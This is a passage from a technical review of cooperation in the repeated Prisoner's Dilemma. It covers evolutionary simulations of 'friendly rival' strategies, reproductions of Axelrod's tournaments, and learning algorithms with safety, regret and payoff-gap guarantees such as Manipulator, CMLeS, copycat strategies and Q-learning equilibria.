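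*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports that reciprocity never arose in ten populations of simulated robots that evolved on their own. These populations consisted mostly of plain defectors. In 15 simulations, the experimenters introduced about one reciprocating robot per generation. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 and led to relatively high levels of helping.

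### Any strategy with three rounds of memory

In their 2023 study, Murase and Baek let mutants use any non-random strategy with up to three rounds of memory. Simple strategies would almost never come up in a uniform draw from this set, so the program first chose how many of its own moves and how many of its co-player's moves each mutant would remember, from zero to three of each. It then picked a strategy with exactly those memory lengths. AllD and TFT each made up about one mutant in 32. One move in a million was an error.

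In a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone else, friendly rivals made up only about 0.1% of the population. This was more than expected by chance, but too little to affect the outcome. Large populations with a high benefit from cooperation consisted mainly of efficient strategies that were not rivals, while small populations or a low benefit favoured rivals that didn't cooperate. In each case, either efficiency or rivalry was usually enough by itself, and strategies with only one of these properties are far more common than those with both.

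Longer memory could reduce cooperation. With eight players and a benefit of six times the cost, the cooperation rate was close to 100 per cent when players remembered one round, but only about 80 per cent when they remembered three. With one round of memory, WSLS kept the population cooperative because no strategy could both exploit it and cooperate well with its own copies. With three rounds, some strategies can do both, including CAPRI.

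### Many small groups

The results were very different when Murase and Baek divided the population into 1,000 groups of two. Players played only within their group but occasionally copied someone from another group. To spread, a strategy had to earn enough against a copy of itself for outsiders to imitate it, and then avoid losing to the other member of the new group.

Suppose the benefit is 3, the cost is 1 and the strength of selection is 15 both within and between groups, as in some of the simulations. Two defectors earn nothing, while two WSLS players or two friendly rivals earn 2 each. The approximate chances of one strategy replacing another in a group are then:

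| Change in a group | Chance that a player copies the outsider | Chance that the new strategy then takes over the group |
|---|---|---|
| AllD to WSLS | Almost 1 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| WSLS to AllD | 1 in 10 trillion | Almost 1 |
| AllD to friendly rival | Almost 1 | 1/2 |
| Friendly rival to AllD | 1 in 10 trillion | 1/2 |

Defectors readily copy WSLS, but the new WSLS player then loses to the defector in the same group. WSLS and AllD therefore coexist for a long time, and cooperation stays at an intermediate level. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) had already reported this coexistence among memory-one strategies. A friendly rival ties with the defector, so it has an even chance of taking over the group, and AllD almost never replaces it afterwards.

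With three rounds of memory available, friendly rivals dominated and cooperation was close to 100 per cent. This hardly depended on the size of the benefit, and held even when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which well-mixed populations cooperated little. The results were similar with two rounds of memory.

Here the friendly rivals arose from random mutation. A run of a billion steps, 1 per cent of them mutations, produces about ten million mutants. One in 16 remembers exactly two moves of each player, and about one in 8,000 of those is a friendly rival. That makes nearly 80 friendly rivals per run from this class alone.

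### Displacement by neutral drift

Friendly rivals dominated only if there was at least about one mutation for every thousand times a strategy was copied between groups. Murase and Baek explain this threshold by neutral drift, in which a strategy spreads by luck without earning more than the strategy it replaces.

AllD can't spread through a population of friendly rivals, because it earns a low payoff there and other groups don't copy it. But a friendly rival can be replaced by an efficient strategy that cooperates fully with it and would lose to a defector. As long as everyone cooperates, the two strategies earn the same, so selection doesn't remove the newcomer. Once it has replaced the friendly rival, defectors can exploit it. In one run with a low mutation rate, a friendly rival held the majority for about 350 million steps before an efficient strategy replaced it, and rivals then began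 to spread.

Frequent mutations protect friendly rivals by introducing new rivals that exploit the efficient strategies before those strategies spread far. The new rivals need to arrive faster than drift can carry a neutral strategy through the population. The chance that drift does this is roughly one divided by the number of groups, or one in a thousand here. With 100 groups, the threshold mutation rate rose to about one in a hundred, as this explanation predicts.

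Murase and Baek point out that their mutants are unrelated to the strategies they replace, so a complex strategy can appear in a population of defectors in a single step. In nature, a mutant usually resembles its parent. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced equally likely mutations with more restricted ones in two classic models, and cooperation fell in both. Whether friendly rivals would still emerge through small changes remains open. Murase and Baek also expect random mutation to be practically useless for finding friendly rivals with much longer memories, because such strategies become ever rarer as memory length increases.

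### Maximum payoff without groups

Cooperation itself can evolve without groups. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated well-mixed populations of 1,000 players, with 1 per cent of players mutating in each generation. Each player met only one or a few random partners before comparing payoffs with someone else. A mutant with two rounds of memory had 16 probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible history. Each was set to 0.0001 a third of the time, 0.9999 a third of the time, and a random number in between the rest of the time.

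Nowak ran this process on 289 games, including Prisoner's Dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. In every game, the population reached the highest possible average payoff, either by cooperating fully or, where it yielded more, by taking turns at exploitation. Memory-one strategies also reached the highest payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but often failed to in the snowdrift game. In donation games, populations of 10,000 memory-one players cooperated at high rates even when the cost was 99.7 per cent of the benefit, but cooperation collapsed at 99.8 per cent.

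Population size made much of the difference. When the cost of cooperating was about 95 per cent of the benefit, players with two rounds of memory achieved a median of 54 per cent of the maximum payoff in populations of 100, and 97 per cent in populations of 1,000. Nowak found that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards leniency and become easy to exploit, a drift similar to the one that displaces friendly rivals. In a large population, moderate mutation maintains a mix of strategies that slows this drift. With 1,000 players, periods of cooperation lasted up to about 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare, but with 100 players, more mutation only shortened them.

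Nowak describes the successful strategies as cooperative and able to correct mistakes, but doesn't test whether a co-player could outscore them. Most are probably not rivals. Players compare payoffs with a random member of the population, who among 1,000 players is almost never someone they have just played, so selection favours a high payoff whether or not the co-player earned more. The memory-one populations can't have contained any friendly rivals, because no memory-one strategy is a friendly rival when players make errors.

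Friendly rivals also rarely appeared in the main simulations. Of the roughly ten million mutants in a run, only about two would have been among the eight non-random friendly rivals with two rounds of memory. In other runs, Nowak allowed only probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.9999, which raises the expected number to about 1,200. These populations also reached the maximum payoff. Yi and colleagues have classified all 65,536 non-random strategies with two rounds of memory, so anyone with the simulation data could look up whether the winners were rivals.

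The highest-cost donation games are a partial exception, because any partner in them is nearly a rival. Let the benefit be 1 and the cost c. A partner can't let a constant defector average more than 1 − c, so it can cooperate with the defector in at most that share of rounds. It falls 1 + c behind each time, so its average loss is at most (1 − c)(1 + c), or 1 − c². No other co-player can get further ahead of it than this. The bound is 0.75 points a round if c is 0.5, but only 0.006 if c is 0.997. If the winners in those games are partners, they almost never lose by much, even though they were never selected for rivalry.

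### Winning matches and scoring points

Axelrod's tournaments are the best-known case of a strategy succeeding without winning its matches. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, revived the original Fortran code of all 63 entries and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT came first in 63 per cent of the repetitions, with an average score of 2.878 points a round. It never finished ahead of its opponent in a match, because it can only tie or end 5 points behind.

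A tournament ranks players by their total points across all matches, not by how many matches they win. Suppose Alice can forgive a defection and earn 20 more points, while Bob earns 25 more. This puts her 5 points further behind Bob, but she gains 20 points on each of the 61 other players. AllD never loses a match, but it gives up all such gains. In the reproduced tournament, the strategies that cooperated less than half the time ranked at the bottom.

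A strategy that allows its co-player to outscore it can even score higher than TFT in a tournament. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first with 2.834 points a round. Such a strategy lets its co-player earn more than it does until both cooperate fully. GTFT came third, and TFT came fourth with 2.812 points.

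TFT's success, unlike its guarantee, also depended on the other entries. Knight and colleagues added every possible set of up to four new strategies from a library of 209, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. TFT still won between 61 and 85 per cent of them, depending on how many strategies were added. But when all 272 strategies competed together, it wasn't among the top 16. Most of the top strategies had been trained by computer, and they appeared to gain by exploiting weaker ones.

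Errors also lowered TFT's rank. When one move in a hundred went wrong, the average cooperation rate among the original entries fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and TFT dropped below tenth place. The entry in tenth place was a program by Otto Borufsen that had come second to TFT in the reproduction without errors. It plays much like TFT but has extra rules for getting out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks how often its co-player has cooperated and switches to defection if the co-player seems random or hostile.

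## Proofs about algorithms that learn during play

Borufsen's program adjusts to its co-player but has no guarantee. Other algorithms adapt during a match and have proofs that cover either every possible co-player or every co-player of a stated kind. Most of these proofs concern the learner's own payoff, but to be a rival, a learner needs a limit on how far its payoff can fall behind its co-player's.

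### The usual guarantees

An algorithm is safe if Alice's average payoff is at least her maximin payoff minus a small amount ε. Her maximin payoff, also called her security value, is the most she can guarantee herself whatever Bob does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1.

A no-regret algorithm does about as well as the best single action in hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines Alice's regret per round after n rounds as

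(1/n) × [total from her best fixed action − total she earned],

where Bob's moves stay as they were. The algorithm has no regret if this vanishes as n grows, whatever Bob does. One standard method is exponential weights. Alice keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and chooses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the totals. With k actions and payoffs from 0 to h, her expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For two actions and payoffs up to 5, that is about 0.08 points a round after 10,000 rounds.

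Targeted optimality means that Alice earns within ε of the best possible payoff against every co-player in a stated class. Compatibility means that two copies of her algorithm, playing each other, earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice's regret can vanish only if she almost stops cooperating. With Bob's moves held fixed, she would have earned 2 points more by defecting in each round of mutual cooperation, and 1 point more in each round when he exploited her. She is then a rival, as AllD is. But Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) that two such learners end up in mutual defection, where each earns 1 point a round. Two TFT players each earn 3 points a round, although each has a regret of 2 points a round forever.

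### Safe, without regret and still behind

Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner can be safe and have no regret while its co-player earns more. Powers and Shoham (2005), in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, use this game:

| | Alice plays Left | Alice plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays Up | Bob 1, Alice 0 | Bob 3, Alice 2 |
| Bob plays Down | Bob 2, Alice 1 | Bob 4, Alice 0 |

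Down always gives Bob more than Up. But if he keeps playing Up, Alice learns to play Right, which gives him 3 and her 2. She has no regret, since Left would have given her 0. Her payoff is also well above her security value of 2/3, but she falls one point further behind Bob in every round.

Bob can do better by playing Up at random in slightly more than a third of rounds. Right is still Alice's best reply, so he averages almost 3.67 and she averages about 0.67. Both guarantees hold even though she earns 3 points a round less than Bob. Economists call Bob's 3.67 his Stackelberg payoff, the most he can earn by committing to a strategy in advance when Alice plays her best reply.

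The same outcome can occur in a game with equal roles. In a snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, if Bob always defects, a no-regret Alice learns to cooperate, since 1 is better than 0. She gets her security value of 1, while Bob gets 4.

Hartline reports that Bob can get more than his Stackelberg payoff against some no-regret algorithms. This can't happen if Alice has no swap regret, a stricter condition that also requires that she couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time she played it. However, *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that if Bob is unsure which of two payoff tables Alice has, no method secures his Stackelberg payoff against every no-regret learner in both cases.

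*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that limits Bob's total payoff to his Stackelberg payoff, adjusted for Alice's budget, plus an excess that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But limiting Bob's payoff doesn't limit his lead over Alice. In the game above, which has no budgets, Bob gets his Stackelberg payoff in the outcome that leaves Alice 3 points behind.

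*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that a regret guarantee limits what the co-player can earn in zero-sum games, though not in general. Alice can use this in any symmetric game whose payoffs she knows, by running a no-regret algorithm on her leads over Bob instead of on her payoffs. Whatever mix of actions Bob has used, at least one fixed action would have kept her level with him or ahead, so her average lead can't be below zero by more than her average regret. This makes her a rival, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the algorithm again learns to defect.

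### Powers and Shoham's algorithm

To cooperate, a learner has to allow for Bob's reactions. But if his next move can depend on the whole match in any way at all, Alice can't learn anything about him, since she sees each history only once. Powers and Shoham therefore assume that he looks back at most k rounds. They ask for safety against everyone, compatibility in self-play and targeted optimality against co-players with this limit. Their algorithm, Manipulator, knows the payoffs and works in four steps:

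1. Alice offers a deal. She picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays her part in it. If Bob departs from his, she holds him to his security value until he returns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the deal, this is TFT.
2. She also explores, by giving every action some chance in the opening phase, and counts what Bob does after each history of k rounds.
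3. If Bob's moves fit a strategy with k rounds of memory, she works out the best reply to it. If they don't fit but the deal has paid off, she keeps to the deal. Otherwise she uses a default learning rule.
4. For the rest of the match, she switches to her maximin strategy whenever her average falls too far below her security value.

Powers and Shoham prove that Manipulator meets all three criteria with high probability, after a training period that depends on |A|^k / λ. Here |A|^k is the number of possible histories (4^k in the Prisoner's Dilemma), and λ is the smallest probability with which Bob chooses any action. If he responds only to Alice's moves, λ counts as 1.

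The division by λ allows for co-players who rarely show what they would do. Suppose Bob always cooperates after mutual cooperation and always defects after Alice defects. If she cooperates while he defects, he returns to cooperation with probability 1 in 1,000. Once he is defecting, he looks like AllD, and Alice has to cooperate alone about 1,000 times to find out that he isn't. By then she is about 5,000 points behind. This loss doesn't affect a long-run average, but few real matches are long enough to make up for it.

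Powers and Shoham also tested Manipulator in matches of 200,000 rounds across many kinds of game. It earned more in self-play than any other algorithm they tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that only offered the deal did better than Manipulator. That program lost nothing to exploration, sent a clearer message and waited longer for its co-players to give in.

### Exploring against Grim trigger

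No learning algorithm can find the best reply to both AllC and Grim trigger, because some experiments can't be undone. Suppose Alice knows that Bob plays one of these two strategies. Against AllC she should always defect and earn 5 a round, and against Grim trigger she should always cooperate and earn 3. Both strategies cooperate until she defects, so she can tell them apart only by defecting. If Bob plays Grim trigger, she gains 2 points in that round and can never again earn more than 1 a round. If she never defects and Bob plays AllC, she gives up 2 points a round.

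Powers and Shoham suggest two ways round this. One is to exclude such co-players, by requiring that Bob respond only to Alice's moves or that he play every action with some chance after every history. The other is to lower the target to the best average that Alice can still reach after an arbitrary opening. A learner who has provoked Grim trigger and now earns 1 a round meets this lower target.

Liu and colleagues replace ordinary regret with a measure that keeps Bob's strategy fixed instead of his moves, so it accounts for how he would have reacted if Alice had played differently. By this measure, two TFT players have no regret. They prove that no algorithm can make the new regret vanish in general unless Bob's memory is imperfect. Limiting him to the last m rounds isn't enough, because he can use his own moves to carry information forward. Grim trigger, for example, needs only one round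 of memory to keep defecting for ever, because its own defection in the last round is enough to make it defect again.

They therefore assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially. For a simplified version of the measure, which considers changing Alice's strategy in one round at a time, their bound contains the factor |A|^(m+1) / √T, where T is the number of rounds played and m is the number of past rounds the algorithm tracks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma |A| is 4, so tracking one more round requires 16 times as many rounds of play to keep this factor the same.

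CAPRI, the friendly rival with three rounds of memory, is strict but more forgiving than Grim trigger. If Alice has provoked a CAPRI player, she can defect three times in a row and then cooperate. The CAPRI player will be back to full cooperation two rounds later, as long as neither player makes a mistake.

### When the co-player's memory is unknown

Manipulator has to know how many rounds Bob remembers. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, developed the approach further and made the class of co-players a setting of the criterion. Their algorithm explores every history as long as the longest memory in that class, even if the actual co-player remembers much less. Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, removed this cost. Their algorithm, CMLeS,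 needs only an upper limit K_max on Bob's memory and finds the true length K by itself:

1. Alice first assumes that Bob is a copy of her. She plays a Nash equilibrium and checks whether his moves match it.
2. If they don't, she repeats one action K_max + 1 times. A copy would do the same. On a later occasion she changes the last of these moves, to see whether Bob is merely reacting to the repeated action.
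3. Once she is certain that Bob isn't a copy, she builds a separate model of him for each memory length from 0 to K_max. She uses the shortest one that predicts his moves as well as the longer ones do.
4. She treats each history of that length as a state and uses a standard reinforcement-learning method to find the best reply.
5. From time to time she compares her average with her security value. If she is too far below it, she plays her maximin strategy until she has made up the difference.

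The last step corrects a mistake in the version Chakraborty and Stone first published, where Alice could settle on a wrong model of an unusual co-player and stay below her security value.

If Bob plays TFT, for example, the model with no memory might predict that he cooperates half the time. The model with one round of memory predicts that he always cooperates after Alice cooperates and never after she defects. These predictions differ by 0.5, which is too much to attribute to chance once Alice has enough data. A model with two rounds of memory makes the same predictions as the one-round model, so she chooses the one-round model.

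To recognise the true length K, she must have seen every possible history of K rounds at least

(8/ψ²) × ln(4/ρ)

times, where ψ is the smallest error that a model with one round less must make and ρ is the accepted chance of a false alarm in each comparison. If ψ is 0.25 and ρ is 0.01, that makes about 770 visits to each history. With five rounds of memory there are 1,024 histories in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would take nearly 800,000 rounds even if Alice could visit them evenly.

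Chakraborty and Stone prove that the time to reach a near-best reply is polynomial in the number of histories of length K, 1/ε, 1/λ and several other quantities. The number of histories grows exponentially with K, but using K instead of K_max can greatly reduce it. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, there are about a billion histories of ten rounds and only 32,768 of five. Chakraborty and Stone set K_max to 10 and tested CMLeS against two players who both defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds. CMLeS identified their memory length after about 2,000 rounds. It played almost optimally after 16,000, far sooner than the proof guarantees, while the algorithm by Powers and colleagues was still exploring.

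A co-player with a long memory is also hard to plan against when its learning rule is known. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives a planning method against learners that count a player's last m actions. The method's running time and its possible shortfall from the best total payoff both grow exponentially with m.

The version of CMLeS that Chakraborty and Stone describe converges in self-play to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, so CMLeS is not a friendly rival. They note that one could tune it to other equilibria of the repeated game.

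Targeted optimality can even force a learner to lose. Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy with a factor of 3 remembers only one round, so it belongs to the class of co-players that CMLeS learns to answer. The best reply is to always cooperate, which is safe for Alice but puts her about 1.82 points further behind every round.

### Imitate, then commit

A learner may also get to watch other players before joining them. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies a population whose members have almost no regret against anyone and are compatible with each other. Each player's payoffs are private. The learner, Alice, sees records of K matches between members, including their payoffs, and then has to cooperate with a member she hasn't met.

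She can't do this without the records, because the members may recognise each other by an arbitrary convention, such as a fixed sequence of opening moves. But she doesn't have to imitate them for a whole match of T rounds:

1. From the records, Alice estimates how a member moves after each history in the first T₀ rounds.
2. She imitates a member for those T₀ rounds. If this goes well, she and Bob reach an outcome that is good by the population's standards.
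3. She then commits to a randomly chosen mix of actions, calculated so that Bob's best reply should earn him at least as much on average as he has earned so far. Since he has almost no regret, he learns to reply well.

The error from imperfect imitation is at most

N^(2(T₀+1)) × |Θ| × T₀² × log K / K,

where N is the number of actions and |Θ| the number of possible payoff types. The number of records needed therefore grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the match. It is still large. With two actions, two types and five rounds of imitation, Alice would need about 36 million records to bring this bound below 0.1.

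Loftin and colleagues also show that some exponential growth is unavoidable. If members identify themselves in their first k moves, there are N^(2k) possible openings. If M of these appear in the records, Alice fails to pass as a member with probability

(1 − 1/N^k) × (1 − M/N^(2k)).

With two actions and five opening moves, she must have seen about 970 of the 1,024 openings to keep this below 5 per cent. In the worst case, a failure deprives Bob of everything he could have earned.

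Both assumptions about the population matter. If the members were compatible but could have regret, they might punish a single mistake forever, as Grim trigger does, and Alice would have to imitate them perfectly. If they had no regret but weren't compatible, even unlimited records might not help, because the members might never reach a good outcome among themselves.

The guarantee is about Bob's "altruistic regret," Loftin and colleagues' term for how far his payoff falls short of his payoff in his worst undominated equilibrium of the single-round game. It doesn't directly cover Alice's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guarantee is almost trivial, because the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. The method suits games where the players' main problem is settling on the same good equilibrium.

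### Tit-for-tat from learned policies

A player using TFT has to know which move counts as cooperation. In a game with many states, such as a video game, cooperation is a long series of moves with no label. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used neural networks to learn a cooperative policy and a defecting policy before the match. They got the cooperative policy by training one pair of policies to maximise the two players' combined reward, and the defecting policy by training another pair in which each player maximised its own reward.

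During the match, Alice starts with the cooperative policy. After each of Bob's actions, she estimates how much more he can expect to earn from it than from the action the cooperative policy would have chosen, by simulating the rest of the game many times with each action. She adds this estimate to his debt. When the debt passes a threshold, she switches to the defecting policy for just long enough to reduce Bob's payoff by more than α times what he gained, where α is greater than 1. Then she cooperates again. Because she judges Bob's actions by how much he gains from them, she doesn't punish him for cooperating in an unfamiliar way.

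Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even an all-knowing Bob does best to cooperate whenever Alice is cooperating. The proof rests on four assumptions, which hold to different degrees for trained networks:

- All cooperative policies work together and divide the rewards in the same way. This is plausible in the symmetric games they tested, but it fails where players must also agree on how to share.
- The defecting policies are an equilibrium even when the players use them for only a few rounds, and Bob earns less under them than under cooperation. Selfish training may not converge to an equilibrium at all.
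- Losing future cooperation costs Bob more than he can gain from any single action. This depends on the game and on how much he values later rewards.
- Alice knows the policies and their values exactly, and there is no noise. Trained networks only approximate both, which is why the practical version needs a threshold.

Even if all four hold, the strategy is not a rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so with α just above 1, Alice punishes him for two rounds and then cooperates again. If he always defects, he gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds while she gets 0, 1 and 1. She averages 0.67, less than her security value. Her punishment ends whatever Bob does, whereas a TFT player would keep defecting until he cooperated, which would make up for his gain.

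Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment. If each punishment were twice as long as the last, Bob could exploit Alice only about once each time the match doubled in length, and his average lead would shrink toward zero. But accidental defections would also lengthen the punishments, so two copies of the algorithm would cooperate less and less.

They tested the method in two games, Coins and a version of the video game Pong. In Coins, two players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but makes the other player lose 2. Two copies of the strategy averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two purely cooperative players. Against a defecting policy, the strategy earned 16 points less than a defector would have, while a pure cooperator earned 58 less. The results in Pong were similar. A version of Grim trigger that compared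 actions instead of their values averaged only 2 points with its own copy in Coins, because it treated any unexpected move as a defection. Later researchers trained agents to switch between policies in related ways.

### Guarantees that limit the payoff gap

Safety, targeted optimality and altruistic regret do not limit how far a learner can fall behind its co-player, and ordinary regret does so only in special cases such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* (Feldman, 2009) describes a "copycat" strategy, devised by Michal Feldman, Adam Kalai and Moshe Tennenholtz, that does limit it in every symmetric two-player game. The learner, Alice, sees her own moves and those of her co-player, Bob, but never a payoff. For any two actions i and j, she counts how often Bob has played i against her j and subtracts how often she has played i against his j. She then pretends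 that i beats j by this amount and plays the minimax strategy of the resulting zero-sum game.

With n actions, her expected average score after T rounds is behind Bob's by at most n/√(2T) times the largest possible lead in a round. In rock-paper-scissors, where TFT can lose every round, if a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the largest lead is 2 points, so the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.04 points a round.

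In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule reduces to comparing how often each player has exploited the other. Alice defects if Bob is ahead and cooperates if she is ahead. If they are level, the rule treats either move as optimal. If she cooperates in that case, she is playing CURE (the strategy that keeps a running count of defections) with a tolerance of zero. The copycat strategy is then a friendly rival, and Bob is never more than 5 points ahead if neither player makes a mistake. If she defects when they are level, two copies of the strategy never start cooperating.

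Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, extended the method to games with many states. Alice keeps a separate imaginary payoff table for each state. Whenever she and Bob choose different actions there, she lowers the value of her action against his and raises the value of the reverse. Over T episodes of H steps each, the expected gap between their total payoffs is at most

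√(2T|S|Hn²),

where |S| is the number of states and payoffs are on a scale from −1 to 1. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps, with 100 states and two actions, this is about 0.9 points per episode, and it shrinks as the number of episodes grows. For the zero-sum case, Ablin and Cohen prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor.

Their result requires that swapping the players' actions also swap their payoffs in every state. Coins doesn't meet this condition, because the player standing next to a coin can pick it up and the other can't. The bound also doesn't guarantee the players any particular payoff. Two copies that always defect satisfy the bound perfectly, and Ablin and Cohen do not prove that copies of their algorithm cooperate.

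## Training experiments with simple learners

The copycat strategy has a built-in limit on how much a learner can lose, but most learning agents have no such limit. They adjust their play to earn more, and whether they become friendly rivals depends on the reward and the opponents they meet. The simplest of them learn a table of moves, a few probabilities or a small automaton, so anyone can check by hand what they have learned.

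### What mutual learning can settle on

A common way to learn a table is Q-learning. For each history it can distinguish, the agent keeps two estimates of its future payoff, one for cooperating next and one for defecting next. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate and sometimes tries the other. After each round, it shifts the estimate for the move it made towards the payoff it received plus γ times its higher estimate for the new history, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A payoff k rounds from now therefore has weight γ^k.

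Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out which strategies two such learners can settle on if they take turns learning. Bob keeps his strategy fixed while Alice learns the best reply to it, then she keeps hers fixed while he learns, and so on. The process stops only when each strategy is a best reply to the other after every history, including histories the players would never reach without a mistake.

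Among the 16 non-random strategies with one round of memory, only three can form such an equilibrium with a copy of themselves over a range of discount factors. AllD always does, Grim trigger does if γ is above (T − R)/(T − P), and WSLS does if γ is above (T − R)/(R − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, the thresholds for Grim trigger and WSLS are 0.5 and 1, so WSLS never qualifies. If the reward for mutual cooperation were 3.1 instead of 3, WSLS would qualify for γ above about 0.9.

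If both players start with TFT and γ is 0.9, both become defectors after three turns of learning. Alice learns first. Against TFT she earns most by always cooperating, because retaliation would only start an alternation, so she switches to AllC. Bob then switches to AllD, his best reply to AllC. Alice's best reply to AllD is also AllD, so she switches to it.

With two rounds of memory, there are too many strategies to solve the equations for each. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) derived a condition that every non-random equilibrium of this kind must meet, and gave three examples. The first applies Grim trigger to the round before last, and the second does the same with WSLS. The third, all-or-none, cooperates only if the players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds. The table gives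 the thresholds for Axelrod's payoffs and shows how each strategy does on the tests for a friendly rival.

| Strategy | Cooperates if | Discount factor needed | Rival? | Do two copies recover from a slip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | Never | Any | Yes | They never cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Both cooperated in the last round | Above 0.5 | Yes | No |
| WSLS | The moves matched in the last round | Above 1, so never | No | Yes |
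| Delayed Grim | Both cooperated in the round before last | Above 0.71 | Yes | No |
| Delayed WSLS | The moves matched in the round before last | Above 1, so never | No | Yes |
| All-or-none | The moves matched in both of the last two rounds | Above 0.62 | No | Yes |

Grim trigger and its delayed version are friendly rivals as long as no player makes a mistake. None of the six strategies is a friendly rival that can also recover from mistakes, because those that recover repeatedly let AllD exploit them.

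TFT-ATFT copes with errors, but Ueda shows that it can't be an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose both players defected in the last round. If Bob plays TFT-ATFT, he cooperates next if, in the round before that, either both players cooperated or he exploited Alice. That earlier round is about to drop out of his memory, so the two cases are identical for Alice from now on, and the same move must be best in both. Under TFT-ATFT she would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. She does better to defect in both, because she gets 5 instead of 3 and they return to cooperation anyway.

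The other three friendly rivals that repair slips in this way fail the condition too. After a slip and a round of mutual defection, the player who slipped has to cooperate while the other defects, and the condition rules out this unequal treatment.

Longer memory doesn't remove the simpler equilibria either. Ueda proved that any equilibrium between learners with short memories is still an equilibrium when both learn with longer memories, because a player gains nothing from extra memory against a fixed strategy with a short memory.

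### Equilibria when learners explore

Learners have to keep trying moves that look worse, and these exploratory moves act like slips. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed which strategies are stable for Q-learners playing the donation game, with cost c and benefit b. The learners choose a move at random with probability ε and otherwise choose the move with the highest estimated value. Stable means that two learners whose estimates start close to an equilibrium return to it.

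AllD is always stable and TFT never is. If ε is less than 1 − c/b, WSLS is stable when

γ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)],

and Grim trigger is stable when

2c / [b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < γ < 2c / [(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and 10% of moves chosen at random, WSLS needs a γ above about 0.65, while Grim trigger needs one between 0.39 and 0.97. Grim trigger has an upper limit because its punishment can end by accident. If Alice cooperates during mutual defection and Bob happens to try cooperation in the same round, both go back to cooperating. A patient enough learner does better by cooperating until this happens, so it stops punishing.

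When patience is high, therefore, only AllD and WSLS remain from this list. In simulations, learners that started from defection could still escape it because their payoff estimates, based on limited samples, fluctuated. Geng and colleagues report that the learners reliably learned WSLS, which AllD can outscore.

### Forty-nine learners and forty-nine mentors

What a learner finds also depends on whom it trains with. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained 49 Q-learners alongside 49 mentors, players whose strategies never change. They used seven mentor strategies, with seven players for each:

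- TFT
- GTFT, here forgiving 30 per cent of defections
- WSLS
- Hold-a-Grudge, which defects for ever after the co-player's first defection
- Fool-Me-Once, which forgives one defection but not a second
- OmegaTFT, a version of TFT that breaks out of alternating exploitation and gives up on erratic co-players
- GradualTFT, which punishes each new defection for longer than the last and then cooperates twice

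In each training match, a learner played 20 rounds against a randomly chosen learner or mentor, and both opened with a random move. Each learner had a table with 20 histories, four for the second round and 16 for later rounds. The eight friendly rivals with two rounds of memory fit into such a table, so the learners could in principle have found one of these strategies.

The reward included a bonus for not losing. For each move, the learner received

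θ × (its payoff in that round) + (1 − θ) × (its average payoff in the match),

but the second part only if its average was at least as high as its co-player's. With θ at 0, only the bonus would matter, and learners might simply defect. Su and colleagues set θ to 0.8 and γ to 0.5. They also chose training payoffs that favour cooperation, with R = 2, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 0.1.

The strategy they picked out is called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, or MTBR. They summarise its table in three rules:

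1. In the second round, cooperate if you cooperated in the first round and the co-player defected.
2. If both players defected in each of the last two rounds, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, copy the co-player's last move.

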